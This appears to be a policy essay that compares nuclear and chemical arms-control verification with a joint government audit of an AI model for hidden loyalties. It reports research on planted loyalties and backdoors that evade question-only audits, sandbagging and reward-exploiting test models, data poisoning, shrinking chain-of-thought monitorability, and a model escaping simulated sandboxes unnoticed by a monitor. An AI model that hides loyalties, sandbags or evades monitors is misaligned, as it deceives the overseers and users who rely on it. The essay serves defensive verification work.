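The 9M729 dispute shows that accusations are harder to settle without inspections, but also why inspections might not have been enough. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range banned by the INF Treaty, and in 2017 it identified the missile as the 9M729. Russia acknowledged the missile but said its range was 480 kilometres, just below the 500-kilometre threshold.

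According to American intelligence, Russia first flew the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher. The treaty allowed such a test if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia then flew it a shorter distance from a mobile launcher. Each test could look legal by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

The INF Treaty had its own consultative commission, which met over the disputed Russian missile in 2016 and 2017 without resolving the issue. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's canister and launcher to foreign officers and journalists. The Americans stayed away, reasonably arguing that nobody could judge the missile's range by looking at it. Russia made accusations of its own, including that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. The United States withdrew from the treaty that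 August.

Continued INF inspections would probably not have exposed the 9M729 missile early. The Americans at Votkinsk monitored a ballistic-missile plant, but another company made the 9M729, and visiting teams could go only to listed sites. Inspectors might have helped once the accusation was public, particularly if Russia had let them examine the missile's fuel tanks and engine. Instead, the United States had to rely on intelligence that it could not fully publish without showing Russia how it was obtained. A measurement that both sides have signed avoids this problem.

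### Challenge inspections that nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses this kind of suspicion by letting any member ask the OPCW for a challenge inspection of any place in another member state, declared or not. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice and has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if at least 31 of its 41 members (three-quarters) vote to do so within 12 hours.

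No state has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, even though members have suspected each other of violations. The United States has repeatedly accused other members, including Russia and Iran, of failing to declare chemical weapons work. After the nerve-agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, Britain accused Russia of having secretly produced the agent, but it asked the OPCW to test samples from England and did not request an inspection in Russia.

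Diplomats and scholars have offered several explanations. A request is a public accusation, and it may reveal what the requesting state knows and how it found out. The accused state can respond by challenging a sensitive site in return. It can also claim that the requesting state abused the procedure, and if the Council agrees, the requesting state may have to pay for the inspection.

The accuser also risks a false acquittal. Inspectors may have to wait up to 108 hours after landing in the country before they can enter the site, so the accused state could have five days from the first notice to clean up. The inspectors can watch the exits for part of that time, and chemical traces may remain. But if they find nothing, the accused state can present the result as proof of innocence.

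Some defenders of the convention think the right may deter violations even though nobody has used it. That is possible, but the effect probably weakens over time as governments come to doubt that anyone will make a request. The longer the right goes unused, the more hostile the first request looks. New START's inspectors did not have this problem because visits were routine, so a team could choose a suspicious base without making an accusation.

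## What a joint audit of an AI model would have to establish

Missile inspectors began with a declared number that a count could show was wrong, but two governments auditing an AI model would have no such number. Suppose a company in one country has built a model that both governments want to use, say to translate and summarise their negotiations. Before relying on it, each government would want assurance that the model its auditors examined is the one answering users, that it has no hidden loyalty to either government or to the company, and that nobody changes it after the auditors leave.

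### Whether the examined model is the one in use

A model's weights are stored in a large file. Auditors can use a standard mathematical function to compute a short string of characters from that file, called a cryptographic fingerprint. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, and nobody can recover the weights from the fingerprint. If the file in the auditors' room and the file in the data centre have the same fingerprint, they are for all practical purposes identical.

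In this respect a model is much easier to check than a warhead. Two copies of a model are identical, and each government can keep the reference on a slip of paper. Designers of warhead templates, by contrast, have to decide how much two genuine warheads may differ, and someone has to guard the reference object.

Showing which file the computers are running is harder. An operator could keep the audited file on one machine and answer users from another running a different file, or give nearly everyone the audited model and a few chosen people a different one. New START's inspectors could more easily confirm that they were at the right silo, because silos don't move. Auditors of a model would need a record, trusted by both sides, that ties the answers people receive to the audited file. Producing one would take trusted hardware or close supervision of the data centre.

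The weights are also only part of the system people use. An operator gives a model standing instructions and may connect it to search tools, a memory or filters. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained some of the test models in *AuditBench* on documents about the conduct of a fictitious model called PRISM-4, and those models showed the conduct when given instructions that identified them as PRISM-4. Auditors who tested the same weights under other instructions might have missed it. A useful fingerprint would therefore have to cover the instructions and software too, which an operator may change far more often than the weights.

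Counting models would achieve little, because one undeclared copy can run on as many computers as its owner has, whereas an undeclared missile adds only one missile to a force. The IAEA can detect missing plutonium by comparing a plant's stock with its records, but this method wouldn't reveal that someone had copied a model's weights, because copying leaves the original intact.

### Whether anyone changes it afterwards

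*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) defines an AI system's integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise its behaviour. Taking the fingerprint again would show whether the file had changed since the audit but, like a tamper-indicating seal, would not prevent a change.

New START had a similar weakness, since a crew could add warheads to a missile the week after a count. But the crew would have needed spare warheads, lifting equipment and time, and the inspectors might choose the same missile again. An operator can swap one model file for another and restore the first before the next check, and satellites would not detect the swap. Occasional visits therefore suit missiles better than models, which need something closer to the IAEA's continuous monitoring with cameras and seals.

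Developers also revise their models to fix faults and improve them, and every revision changes the fingerprint. A changed fingerprint therefore doesn't show whether a revision was legitimate or planted a loyalty. The governments could freeze the audited version and accept that it will fall behind newer ones, or they could repeat the audit after each revision.

The evidence is against auditing only the large revisions to save effort, because neither the size of a revision nor a quick retest is a good guide to how much the revision matters. Sheshadri and colleagues gave a model with 70 billion weights hidden behaviours by training a comparatively small set of additional weights. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, planted a loyalty in smaller models and found that the models' answers to ordinary questions hardly changed.

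### What more access gives away

An inspector who learned the design of a warhead would still have needed plutonium and a factory to build one. A copied model needs only computers to run it, and copying leaves no physical trace, so the inspected party might never find out.

Auditors can work with several levels of access, and the inspected party reveals more at each. At the lowest level, they can only put questions to the model, but even then a rival that collected enough answers could use them to help train its own model. Auditors learn more if they can record the activity inside the model as it answers, and more still if they hold the weights and can run any experiment they like. The training data may be as valuable as the weights, because the data show how the developer made the model and could help a rival make a better one.

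New START's inspectors could count warheads under covers without learning their design. A model's disposition is harder to inspect separately, because the weights that would produce a hidden loyalty also produce everything that makes the model useful. How much access a government should have to grant depends on how much each level of access helps auditors find a hidden loyalty, which researchers have begun to measure.

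### Auditing games and AuditBench

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden objective and other teams try to discover it. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 game in which the model had learned to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. Three of the four teams discovered this. Those three could study the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only question the model.

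The other game concerned sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability on a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried ten ways of detecting it and published the results in December 2025. Questioning alone was not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

Human teams can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator and gave it 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One was to subtly favour Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The researchers had also trained every model to be less likely to admit to its behaviour. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any was right.

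| What the agent could use besides ordinary conversation | Access needed | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Questions and instructions | 35.5% |
| Reports from an automated testing program, Petri | Questions and instructions | 30.9% |
| A helper model that wrote varied openings for the model to continue as plain text | Control over how the model's text begins | 58.0% |
| A helper model that had the model write the user's side of a conversation | Control over whose turn the model writes | 53.2% |
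| A tool that altered the model's internal activity to encourage honesty | Internal activity | 22.3% |

The tools that read or altered the models' internal activity did worse than the best prompting tools. If that held generally, the inspected party could keep the weights to itself without weakening the audit much. But the 2025 game in which the better-informed teams won suggests the opposite. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that their agent often failed to use good evidence when a tool supplied it, so its results may understate how much the tools could help a skilled person. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and newer agents may well do better.

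Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model under investigation. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

One of the 14 behaviours resembles loyalty to the developer. The model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic, an AI company, and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely detected this through conversation alone, and none of the tools that used internal activity helped. When a helper model had the test models write the user's side of the conversation, they produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which gave the agent a clue. The agent then succeeded in 15 and 14 of 16 runs on the two versions with the weaker training against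 confession.

These rates are hard to turn into assurance. Every model in AuditBench had something to find, so the results do not show how often the agent would accuse an innocent model. Suppose, generously, that it never would. If a government thinks there is a probability p that a model has a hidden loyalty, and an audit finds such loyalties with probability d, then after a clean audit the probability is

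p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)

If a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a hidden loyalty, an audit that finds nothing would lower that estimate to 9.5 percent if the audit had a 58 percent chance of detecting such a loyalty, but only to 16 percent if it had a 22 percent chance. Repeating the audit would help less than repeating a warhead count, because auditors who rerun the same tests will probably miss the same loyalty again, while inspectors who open a different missile each year get new evidence.

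### Looking for a loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger's experiment is closer to what a joint audit would face. They trained three open models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, to favour one politician. If a user held extreme views and acting on them would help this politician, the models encouraged the user to act. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70 percent of test conversations that met the condition, and in at most 1 percent of conversations about a different politician.

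The auditors could only question the models. They tried five techniques and collected 30 answers for each combination of technique, model and prior knowledge. None of the answers revealed a hidden loyalty when the auditors knew only that a model might have one, or when they also knew what kind of situation brought it out. Once they knew which politician the model served, the best technique revealed the loyalty in 17 percent of one model's answers.

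That 17 percent is the share of answers that revealed the loyalty, five out of 30, not the share of audits that would succeed. An auditor who asked 30 such questions would probably get at least one revealing answer, but might not recognise it, because Lamerton and Roger knew what they had planted and an auditor would not. They also trained three models on data in which the loyalty made up a much smaller share, and in those no technique revealed it in more than one answer out of 30.

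Petri, the automated testing program, could distinguish the loyal models from ordinary ones only when it was given both the politician and the situation. Even then, the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 percent of conversations before it was trained to be loyal. Auditors would therefore need a baseline, such as the same model's results for other politicians. With full information, the five questioning techniques drew loyal answers from the middle-sized model 18 percent of the time for the real politician and 4 to 8 percent for four others.

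Joint auditors would have one advantage over Lamerton and Roger's auditors, because they would start with a short list of parties the model might favour. Testing for 1,000 possible beneficiaries in 200 kinds of situation, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take four million conversations. Testing for only the two governments and the developer would take 12,000. Missile inspectors could never have made that many checks. But a model might favour a minister, an intelligence agency or an ally instead of a whole government, and the 200 situations might not include one that reveals the bias.

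Checking the training data gave the best results. An AI monitor rated samples of 100 training conversations for signs of trouble, from one to five. When one in eight conversations was part of the planted loyalty, five of the seven with the top rating were planted. When the share was one in 32, one of the three with the top rating was planted. Lamerton and Roger consider this a useful first line of defence, but warn that a more sophisticated attacker might get past it.

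The monitor would be much less useful on the data behind a large model. In each of the three samples with a known small share of planted conversations, it gave its top rating to two harmless conversations, roughly 2 percent of the harmless total. In a billion documents, that rate would produce about 20 million false alarms. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple trigger in models of up to 13 billion weights. A loyalty that has to work in varied situations probably takes more, since Lamerton and Roger needed far more examples for the loyalty they planted than for a fixed trigger phrase. Still, the auditors would have to search an enormous amount of data, and the developer would have to let a rival government's experts read it.

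Lamerton and Roger did not test methods that use the model's weights, and they think such methods might succeed where questioning failed. Nobody has yet reported testing these methods on a loyalty like the one they studied, and this may be the most important missing experiment for a joint audit.

### How far the test results carry over

All these researchers planted the behaviours themselves, in models much smaller than today's best. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that tools' ability to read a planted quirk from a model's internal activity varied substantially with the training method, even when the quirk was equally strong. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 19 models from that study and found that one tool worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Clumsy training had damaged some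 of the others, so tests on them may underrate the tool.

The figures may also err in the opposite direction. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training of this kind leaves traces in a small part of the model, which may make a planted behaviour easier to find than one that developed more gradually. A government should therefore not read 58 percent, or any other figure here, as the chance that its own auditors would succeed.

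Banerjee and Aarne distinguish loyalties by sophistication. They expect standard tests to catch a general political bias fairly easily. A model that schemed for its master in any situation, without a trigger, would be much more dangerous, but they think current models lack the awareness, intelligence and agency for that. Awareness, at least, has advanced quickly. In a pre-release test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 percent of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's latest findings. A model that suspects a test may behave differently during it, as the staff of a missile base might on the day of an inspection.

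### Visible reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and auditors read it for signs of a motive. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how this and other kinds of oversight might degrade. By December AISI had measurements, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

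One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing out any steps. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. The more a model can work out without writing it down, the less its written reasoning has to contain. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. This result does not show how often models leave things out unprompted.

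Monitoring only a model's actions can miss an escape. AISI had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes (closed-off computer environments) while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and it refused to try in 64 percent of runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

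AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that oversight matters more because developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended. Monitoring still works fairly well when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but the institute saw no sign that the decline in monitorability would reverse by itself. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI likewise expect visible reasoning to become a weaker guide as models grow more capable (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026). If governments spent several years negotiating an audit based on reading a model's reasoning, the audit might have lost much of its value by the time they signed.

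### Whether nuclear experience is a reason for optimism

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) argues that, with preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI treaties would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors managed. On secrecy, Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were and let inspectors near sensitive objects. He estimates that inspecting data centres would cost about the same as IAEA inspections, or less. On the lack of precedents, he replies that every strong nuclear verification system grew out of a weaker one. For instance, the IAEA began with research reactors, and the superpowers inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

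He recommends developing ways to inspect AI chips without exposing what runs on them, and setting up an early, incomplete inspection system that governments could strengthen later. He also says that the strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures. That is true only if intelligence agencies count as part of those systems, because they, not inspectors, discovered Russia's banned 9M729 missile.

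Baker writes about large training runs on specialised chips. His argument applies fairly well to showing which model a data centre is running and whether anyone has replaced it, because both depend on hardware that inspectors can visit. It applies poorly to the model's loyalty, because a government could know what every chip had done for a year and still not know whom the model favoured.

A defender of the analogy could answer that nuclear inspectors never verified intentions either. As Baker explains, they track uranium and plutonium because getting the material is the hardest step in making a bomb. Auditors could similarly check how a company made its model, including what data it used and who had access to that data. This is probably the best use of the analogy, and Lamerton and Roger's results give this approach some support. But a developer would have to show a rival its most valuable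 records, and nothing needed to give a model a hidden loyalty is as rare or as easy to detect as plutonium.

In Lawfare, Wasil raises a political objection to an "IAEA for AI". The Iran nuclear deal took effect in 2016, and the United States left it two years later and restored sanctions, so a change of government in one powerful country can undo years of work. Governments also founded the IAEA after seeing what atomic bombs did, whereas experts still disagree about the dangers of AI. Wasil still sees value in inspection, because inspectors gave governments useful information even when enforcement failed, and an agreement that holds for only a few decades could give researchers time to make AI safer.

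Enforcement should matter less in a joint audit than in a weapons treaty, because a government that is unhappy with the result can stop using the model without going to the Security Council. Stopping gets harder once its ministries depend on the model, so a hidden loyalty discovered after two years of use could still do great damage.

Other critics reject the IAEA comparison because the technology, the means of enforcement and the role of states all differ. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) replies that these objections are too general. She assesses whether each of 24 agency tools is technically, institutionally and politically feasible for AI, and how soon. A shared database of public information about AI rates highly because researchers could build one without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting by developers rates in the middle. Itemised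 inventories, the closest equivalent of the IAEA's lists of nuclear material, rate low because no international body has the power to demand them.

Two governments that had agreed on an audit could give a joint body that power, so the low rating may be too pessimistic for them. But the inventory Krawec has in mind lists chips, servers and cooling systems. It would help auditors find the computers that run a model, but not determine the model's loyalties.

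Daley accepts arms control as a source of methods but doubts that the strategic situations are similar. Nuclear treaties rested partly on parity, since each side could destroy the other. If a lead in AI might last, the leading country has little reason to accept limits or reveal its progress. This objection applies less to a joint audit, because both governments want to use the model and neither has to stop developing its own.

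His other warnings apply more directly. He borrows a comparison between missile silos and biotechnology from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. A silo has one purpose, but a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. An AI model is more like the fermenter, because the same weights serve every purpose at once.

Daley also describes a vicious circle. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see, the restrictions leave doubt, and opponents of the agreement use the doubt to demand more access, which revives the fear of spying. Tools that extract more evidence of cheating from the same data can make this worse, because they also extract more secrets. Baker expects better technology to make agreement easier, while Daley thinks it can make it harder. Both could be right about different tools, since a fingerprint reveals almost nothing, while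 a program that reads a model's internal activity may reveal a great deal.

The underlying problem is proving a negative, in this case that no situation would trigger a hidden loyalty in the model. In the test-ban debates, a state could in principle muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The method was real, but nobody was sure how practical it was, and opponents of a ban could always assume the worst. Opponents of a joint audit could likewise always suggest a trigger that nobody had tried. Geology and engineering at least limited how large a cavity a state could dig, but nobody has found a comparable limit on the situations that might trigger a hidden loyalty.

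Daley proposes making doubt explicit instead of trying to remove it. The two sides would agree in advance which threats to test for, have independent teams repeat the tests, and report how uncertain the results are. He wants this work to begin before governments commit to positions, as it did when an international group of seismologists and other experts spent two decades preparing the monitoring system for a complete ban on nuclear tests. AI changes too fast for such long preparation, so he proposes short rounds of testing. His plan is close to Baker's early, incomplete system, though Daley expects less from it.

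The governments would still have to decide how much undetected loyalty they could tolerate. Under New START, the violations most likely to escape the warhead counts were small ones, which also mattered least. This is not true of hidden loyalties. Auditors would probably notice if a model favoured one side slightly in every answer, and the bias might do little harm. But if the model favoured that side only once, in the week of a crisis, the bias would be much harder to catch and could do far more harm.

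## People, access and shared computers in a joint AI audit

Suppose the two governments decide to audit the negotiation model together before their ministries start using it. The company that built the model is in one of the two countries, so that country's government is the inspected party and the other is the inspecting party. Both send teams, because the inspected party also wants to know whether the company, or a spy inside it, has tampered with the model.

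The governments that signed the missile treaties controlled the bases they opened. In an AI audit, the inspected government first has to make a private company cooperate, as a government under IAEA safeguards does with a privately owned nuclear plant. The company may resist more than an army would, because the inspectors' country probably has AI companies that would like to see the inspected company's work.

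### Who may join the teams

The governments could borrow START I's procedure. The inspecting party sends a list of, say, 20 experts, and the inspected party has 20 days to object to any of them on specific grounds. The inspecting party then picks a team of six from the remaining names.

START I gives conflicting guidance on how wide the grounds for refusing an inspector should be. A missile inspector usually spent a day or two at a site, but AI evaluators need much longer. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit research lab Transluce describes a six-week stay at OpenAI by its staff. Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). START I classed people who stayed that long at a missile plant as resident monitors,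 whom the inspected party could refuse for any reason. But if auditors are scarce, a government with that right could remove the best of them, as Iran did with the IAEA's enrichment specialists.

START I's narrow grounds for objecting to visiting inspectors, such as an indictment or an earlier expulsion, would also miss the most obvious problem. A nominee might work for a competing AI company and could use the audited company's methods there a month later. The governments would probably add a current job at a competitor, or shares in one, as a ground for objection. This would suit START I's approach, because employment usually leaves a record that both sides can check.

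That ground could exclude much of the list. If 12 of the 20 nominees work for AI companies, eight remain, and three more objections would leave the inspecting party without a full team. OpenAI's rules for outside evaluators include cooling-off periods, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. A year away from the industry would make a nominee less useful to a competitor, but also less up to date as an auditor.

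Friendships are harder to cover with a rule. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, as admitting that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges concludes that METR cannot act as a check on Anthropic, but METR's small staff and Anthropic's power to end the arrangement, which Gyges also cites, seem to be stronger reasons than the social ties. In the joint audit, social ties would mostly affect the inspected party's own team, whose members may have worked with the company's engineers. The foreign team would bring some of the independence that a domestic audit lacks.

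Today the audited company has the final say over who gets access. Transluce reports that its staff need OpenAI's approval and that OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. An inspecting party that feared a biased audit would be unlikely to accept such a rule.

Narrow grounds for refusing auditors could still work if the inspected party does not have to rely on each auditor's honesty. The Soviet Union admitted former American military attachés as missile inspectors while its escorts controlled what they saw. Similarly, a government could tolerate a suspected spy on the audit team if that person could not carry the weights out of the building. It might also want to refuse a few nominees without giving reasons, such as two from the list of 20, in case it has secret intelligence about them. Some courts let lawyers reject a few jurors without giving reasons.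 The inspecting party could lose its two best people but not its whole team.

AI agents could do some of the work of scarce experts, as the agent in AuditBench did. But an agent from either country might itself have a hidden loyalty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) report by Scher and Thiergart (2024), suggests using a mutually trusted AI system as an evaluator, but says this would require favourable developments in the technology. Until then, each team would have to bring its own agent and check the findings of the other team's agent.

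### What companies let evaluators see and publish

In October 2026 Anthropic gave a METR team "employee-like access" (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The following month OpenAI made agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models. The table compares three of these arrangements. The terms for METR come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and those for Apollo Research come from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

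| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | A handful of models, including their unedited reasoning, and selected tests and records | Selected models and earlier versions, relevant training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
| What the company can ask or require evaluators to leave out | Sensitive information in preset categories, with Anthropic deciding what belongs in them | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI | Confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable |
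| What evaluators can say about these limits | Whether Anthropic removed anything and whether findings depended on it | Which access OpenAI refused and how restrictions affected the conclusions | How removals affected the conclusions |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive than that. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomes the pilot but says it does not meet Altman's commitment.

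Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can withhold much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, a broader category than the preset ones EconoTimes describes.

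A British parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic about the missing material. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, declined on 4 December to provide it because it could accelerate other AI developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". A rival government would be even less likely to see such evidence afterwards, so its own experts would need to see it during the joint audit visit.

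The governments could borrow a rule from Apollo Research's interviews with OpenAI's employees. Apollo Research can publish what the employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI will not confirm something, Apollo Research can disclose the refusal. Unlike New START's rule on talking to base staff, this would let auditors question engineers directly while giving the company a chance to correct mistakes. The inspecting party would still need the right to report unconfirmed statements privately to its own government.

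### Which files the auditors can open

The inspecting party asks for the weights, the operator's instructions, the surrounding software and the training records. The weights alone would not be enough, because the same model can behave differently under different instructions.

The inspecting party would also want earlier versions of the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught some recent incidents, which began much earlier in development. If a bias towards one government first appeared between two saved versions, auditors would know which stage of training to examine.

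The company does not want foreigners to read all its training data. A compromise, modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention's limit on buildings, would let the auditors read 10,000 training documents of their own choosing. If someone planted one document in every thousand, a random sample would almost certainly include at least one. But if someone planted 250 documents among a billion, the chance of including any would be only 0.25 percent. The auditors might also fail to recognise a planted document when they read it. Random sampling therefore protects mainly against loyalties that take many examples to plant.

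### Committing to the files before the tests

Before the auditors say what they will test, the company computes a hash, or cryptographic fingerprint, of the weights and gives it to both governments. This commits the company to one file, much as New START's declarations committed the inspected party before inspectors chose a missile.

The company also has to commit to the operator's instructions, which may be only a page long. An outsider could guess likely wordings and fingerprint each one until a fingerprint matched the company's. The company can prevent this by adding a long secret random number to the instructions before it computes the fingerprint. It then reveals the instructions and the number in the audit room.

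For the training data, the company can fingerprint each document, combine the fingerprints in pairs, fingerprint each pair, and repeat until one is left. It gives the governments only that last fingerprint. When an auditor picks a document, the company produces it along with the intermediate fingerprints that connect it to the last one, about 30 for a set of a billion documents. The company therefore cannot replace an awkward document after the auditors have chosen it.

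The governments can also make commitments to each other. Each team lists its tests in advance, along with the results it would consider suspicious, and gives the other team a fingerprint of that list. It reveals the list itself only after the tests. This stops the company from training the model to pass the tests, and makes it harder for either government to invent a complaint after seeing the results.

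But a fingerprint identifies a file without describing its contents, so a company that planted a loyalty in a model can commit to the weights as easily as an honest company can.

### Re-running part of the training

The auditors can check whether the declared data produced the model by repeating part of the training. During training, a company regularly saves copies of the weights. It commits to each copy, along with the data, program and random numbers used between one copy and the next. The auditors choose two consecutive copies at random and run the declared program on the declared data, starting from the first copy. They should arrive at the second.

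Suppose the training has 1,000 equal stretches and the company used undeclared data in ten. If the auditors re-ran 50 stretches chosen at random, they would have a 40 percent chance of including at least one of the ten. For a 95 percent chance, they would have to re-run about 260, using roughly a quarter of the original computing. If a short final stage taught the model how to behave, the auditors could re-run all of that stage and sample the rest.

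The repeated result may not match exactly even if the company is honest. AI chips can add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding, and small differences grow over many steps. The teams must either control the order of the calculations or accept a margin of error, and a dishonest company might hide a change within that margin. Detecting data and programs designed to fool this kind of check is also an open problem, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

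A perfect match would still not rule out a planted loyalty. If the company declares the documents that planted it, re-running the training on them will plant it again. The check confirms that the company's records are true, which makes them worth searching, but someone still has to recognise the suspicious documents.

### A closed room with two computers

All this work needs a computer that both governments trust. Baker and colleagues suggest small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure. For the invented audit, a simple version would be a closed room with no outside connection and two separate computers, one for each team. The company brings in a sealed copy of the files. Each team checks the files' fingerprint on its own computer, runs the agreed tests and compares its results with the other team's.

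This arrangement makes authentication much easier, because neither government has to trust a result from the other's computer. Certification is harder, because the inspecting party's computer could secretly store the weights, so that computer never leaves the room. After the audit, the two teams together destroy every part of the computer that can hold data. The inspected party can also ask for several identical computers, choose one for the audit and take another apart beforehand, as the Los Alamos team proposed for warhead detectors.

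Only a signed paper report leaves the room. A model with 400 billion weights fills about 400 gigabytes if each weight takes one byte, while ten pages of text hold about 30 kilobytes. A spy who hid part of the model in the report's wording could smuggle out less than a ten-millionth of the weights. The governments would still have to search the auditors for storage devices and shield the room against radio signals.

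The auditors' memories are harder to control. An engineer might remember how the company combined its data or fixed a fault in training, and a competitor could find that useful even without the model's weights. Anthropic gave the same reason for removing evidence from METR's report. New START inspectors posed less of this risk, because seeing a covered warhead did not teach them how to build one.

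Keeping the files in the room also protects them from outsiders who attack the auditors' systems. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) reports that attackers stole a key for using public models in March and probed METR's infrastructure in May. METR believes they reached no sensitive information but considered both incidents near misses.

If both computers use the same type of chip, the teams can compare results closely, but an alteration by the manufacturer could affect both. Chips from different manufacturers avoid that danger but round numbers differently, so the two computers may give different answers to the same question. The fingerprints will still match, because computing them involves no rounding. For the other tests, the teams can compare totals instead of individual answers. If the AI model favours one government 5 percent of the time and each computer produces 10,000 answers,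 chance alone would rarely separate the two results by more than one percentage point.

The inspecting party may also have trouble getting suitable chips. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, for example, so a Chinese team might have to buy its computer from an American supplier, which could alter it before delivery. The 1980s electronics that some warhead researchers favour could not run a large AI model.

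### Proving which model answered

After the audit, both countries' ministries send their questions to the company's data centre. Auditors could later re-run a random sample of the questions to check that the answers came from the audited model. But the company might use another model for a single answer that matters in a crisis, and the sample would probably miss it. If that were one answer in a million, re-running 1,000 questions would have only a 0.1 percent chance of including it.

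A newer method lets users check every answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that commits to a model's weights and then produces a mathematical proof that this model generated a particular reply. The user can check the proof without seeing the weights or repeating the computation.

FlashProve is slow by commercial standards. In tests on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion weights, it needed about 72 times as much computing per chip as ordinary use of the model, and about 94 times as much under the heaviest load, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). One high-end chip processed about 110 tokens, or pieces of words, per second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens was 18.78 megabytes, and checking it took about 17 seconds.

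A mass-market service could hardly afford this, but two ministries might. If they sent 10,000 requests of that size each day, producing the proofs would take about 26 hours on one chip, so two chips could keep up. The proofs would fill 188 gigabytes a day. A larger model would be more expensive, but the cost should still be small for a government that depends on the answers.

The proofs must also cover the operator's instructions, because the company could otherwise run the audited weights with secret instructions to favour one side. FlashProve does not guarantee that its running code exactly matches its mathematical description, so each government would want to examine the published checking program or write its own. Even then, the proof would only show that an answer came from the weights the auditors tested, and any loyalty they had missed would still be there.

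### Secure chips and the flexHEG proposal

Some AI chips already have a secure mode that keeps programs and data hidden even from the computer's operator. In the joint audit, such a chip would fingerprint the model and the test program as it loads them and sign the fingerprints with a secret key stored inside it. The inspecting party would check the signature. The chip would act as an information barrier, running only programs that both governments had approved and releasing only the agreed test results.

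Someone who extracted that secret key could forge a signature for a different model, and the chip's manufacturer might have kept a copy of the key. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

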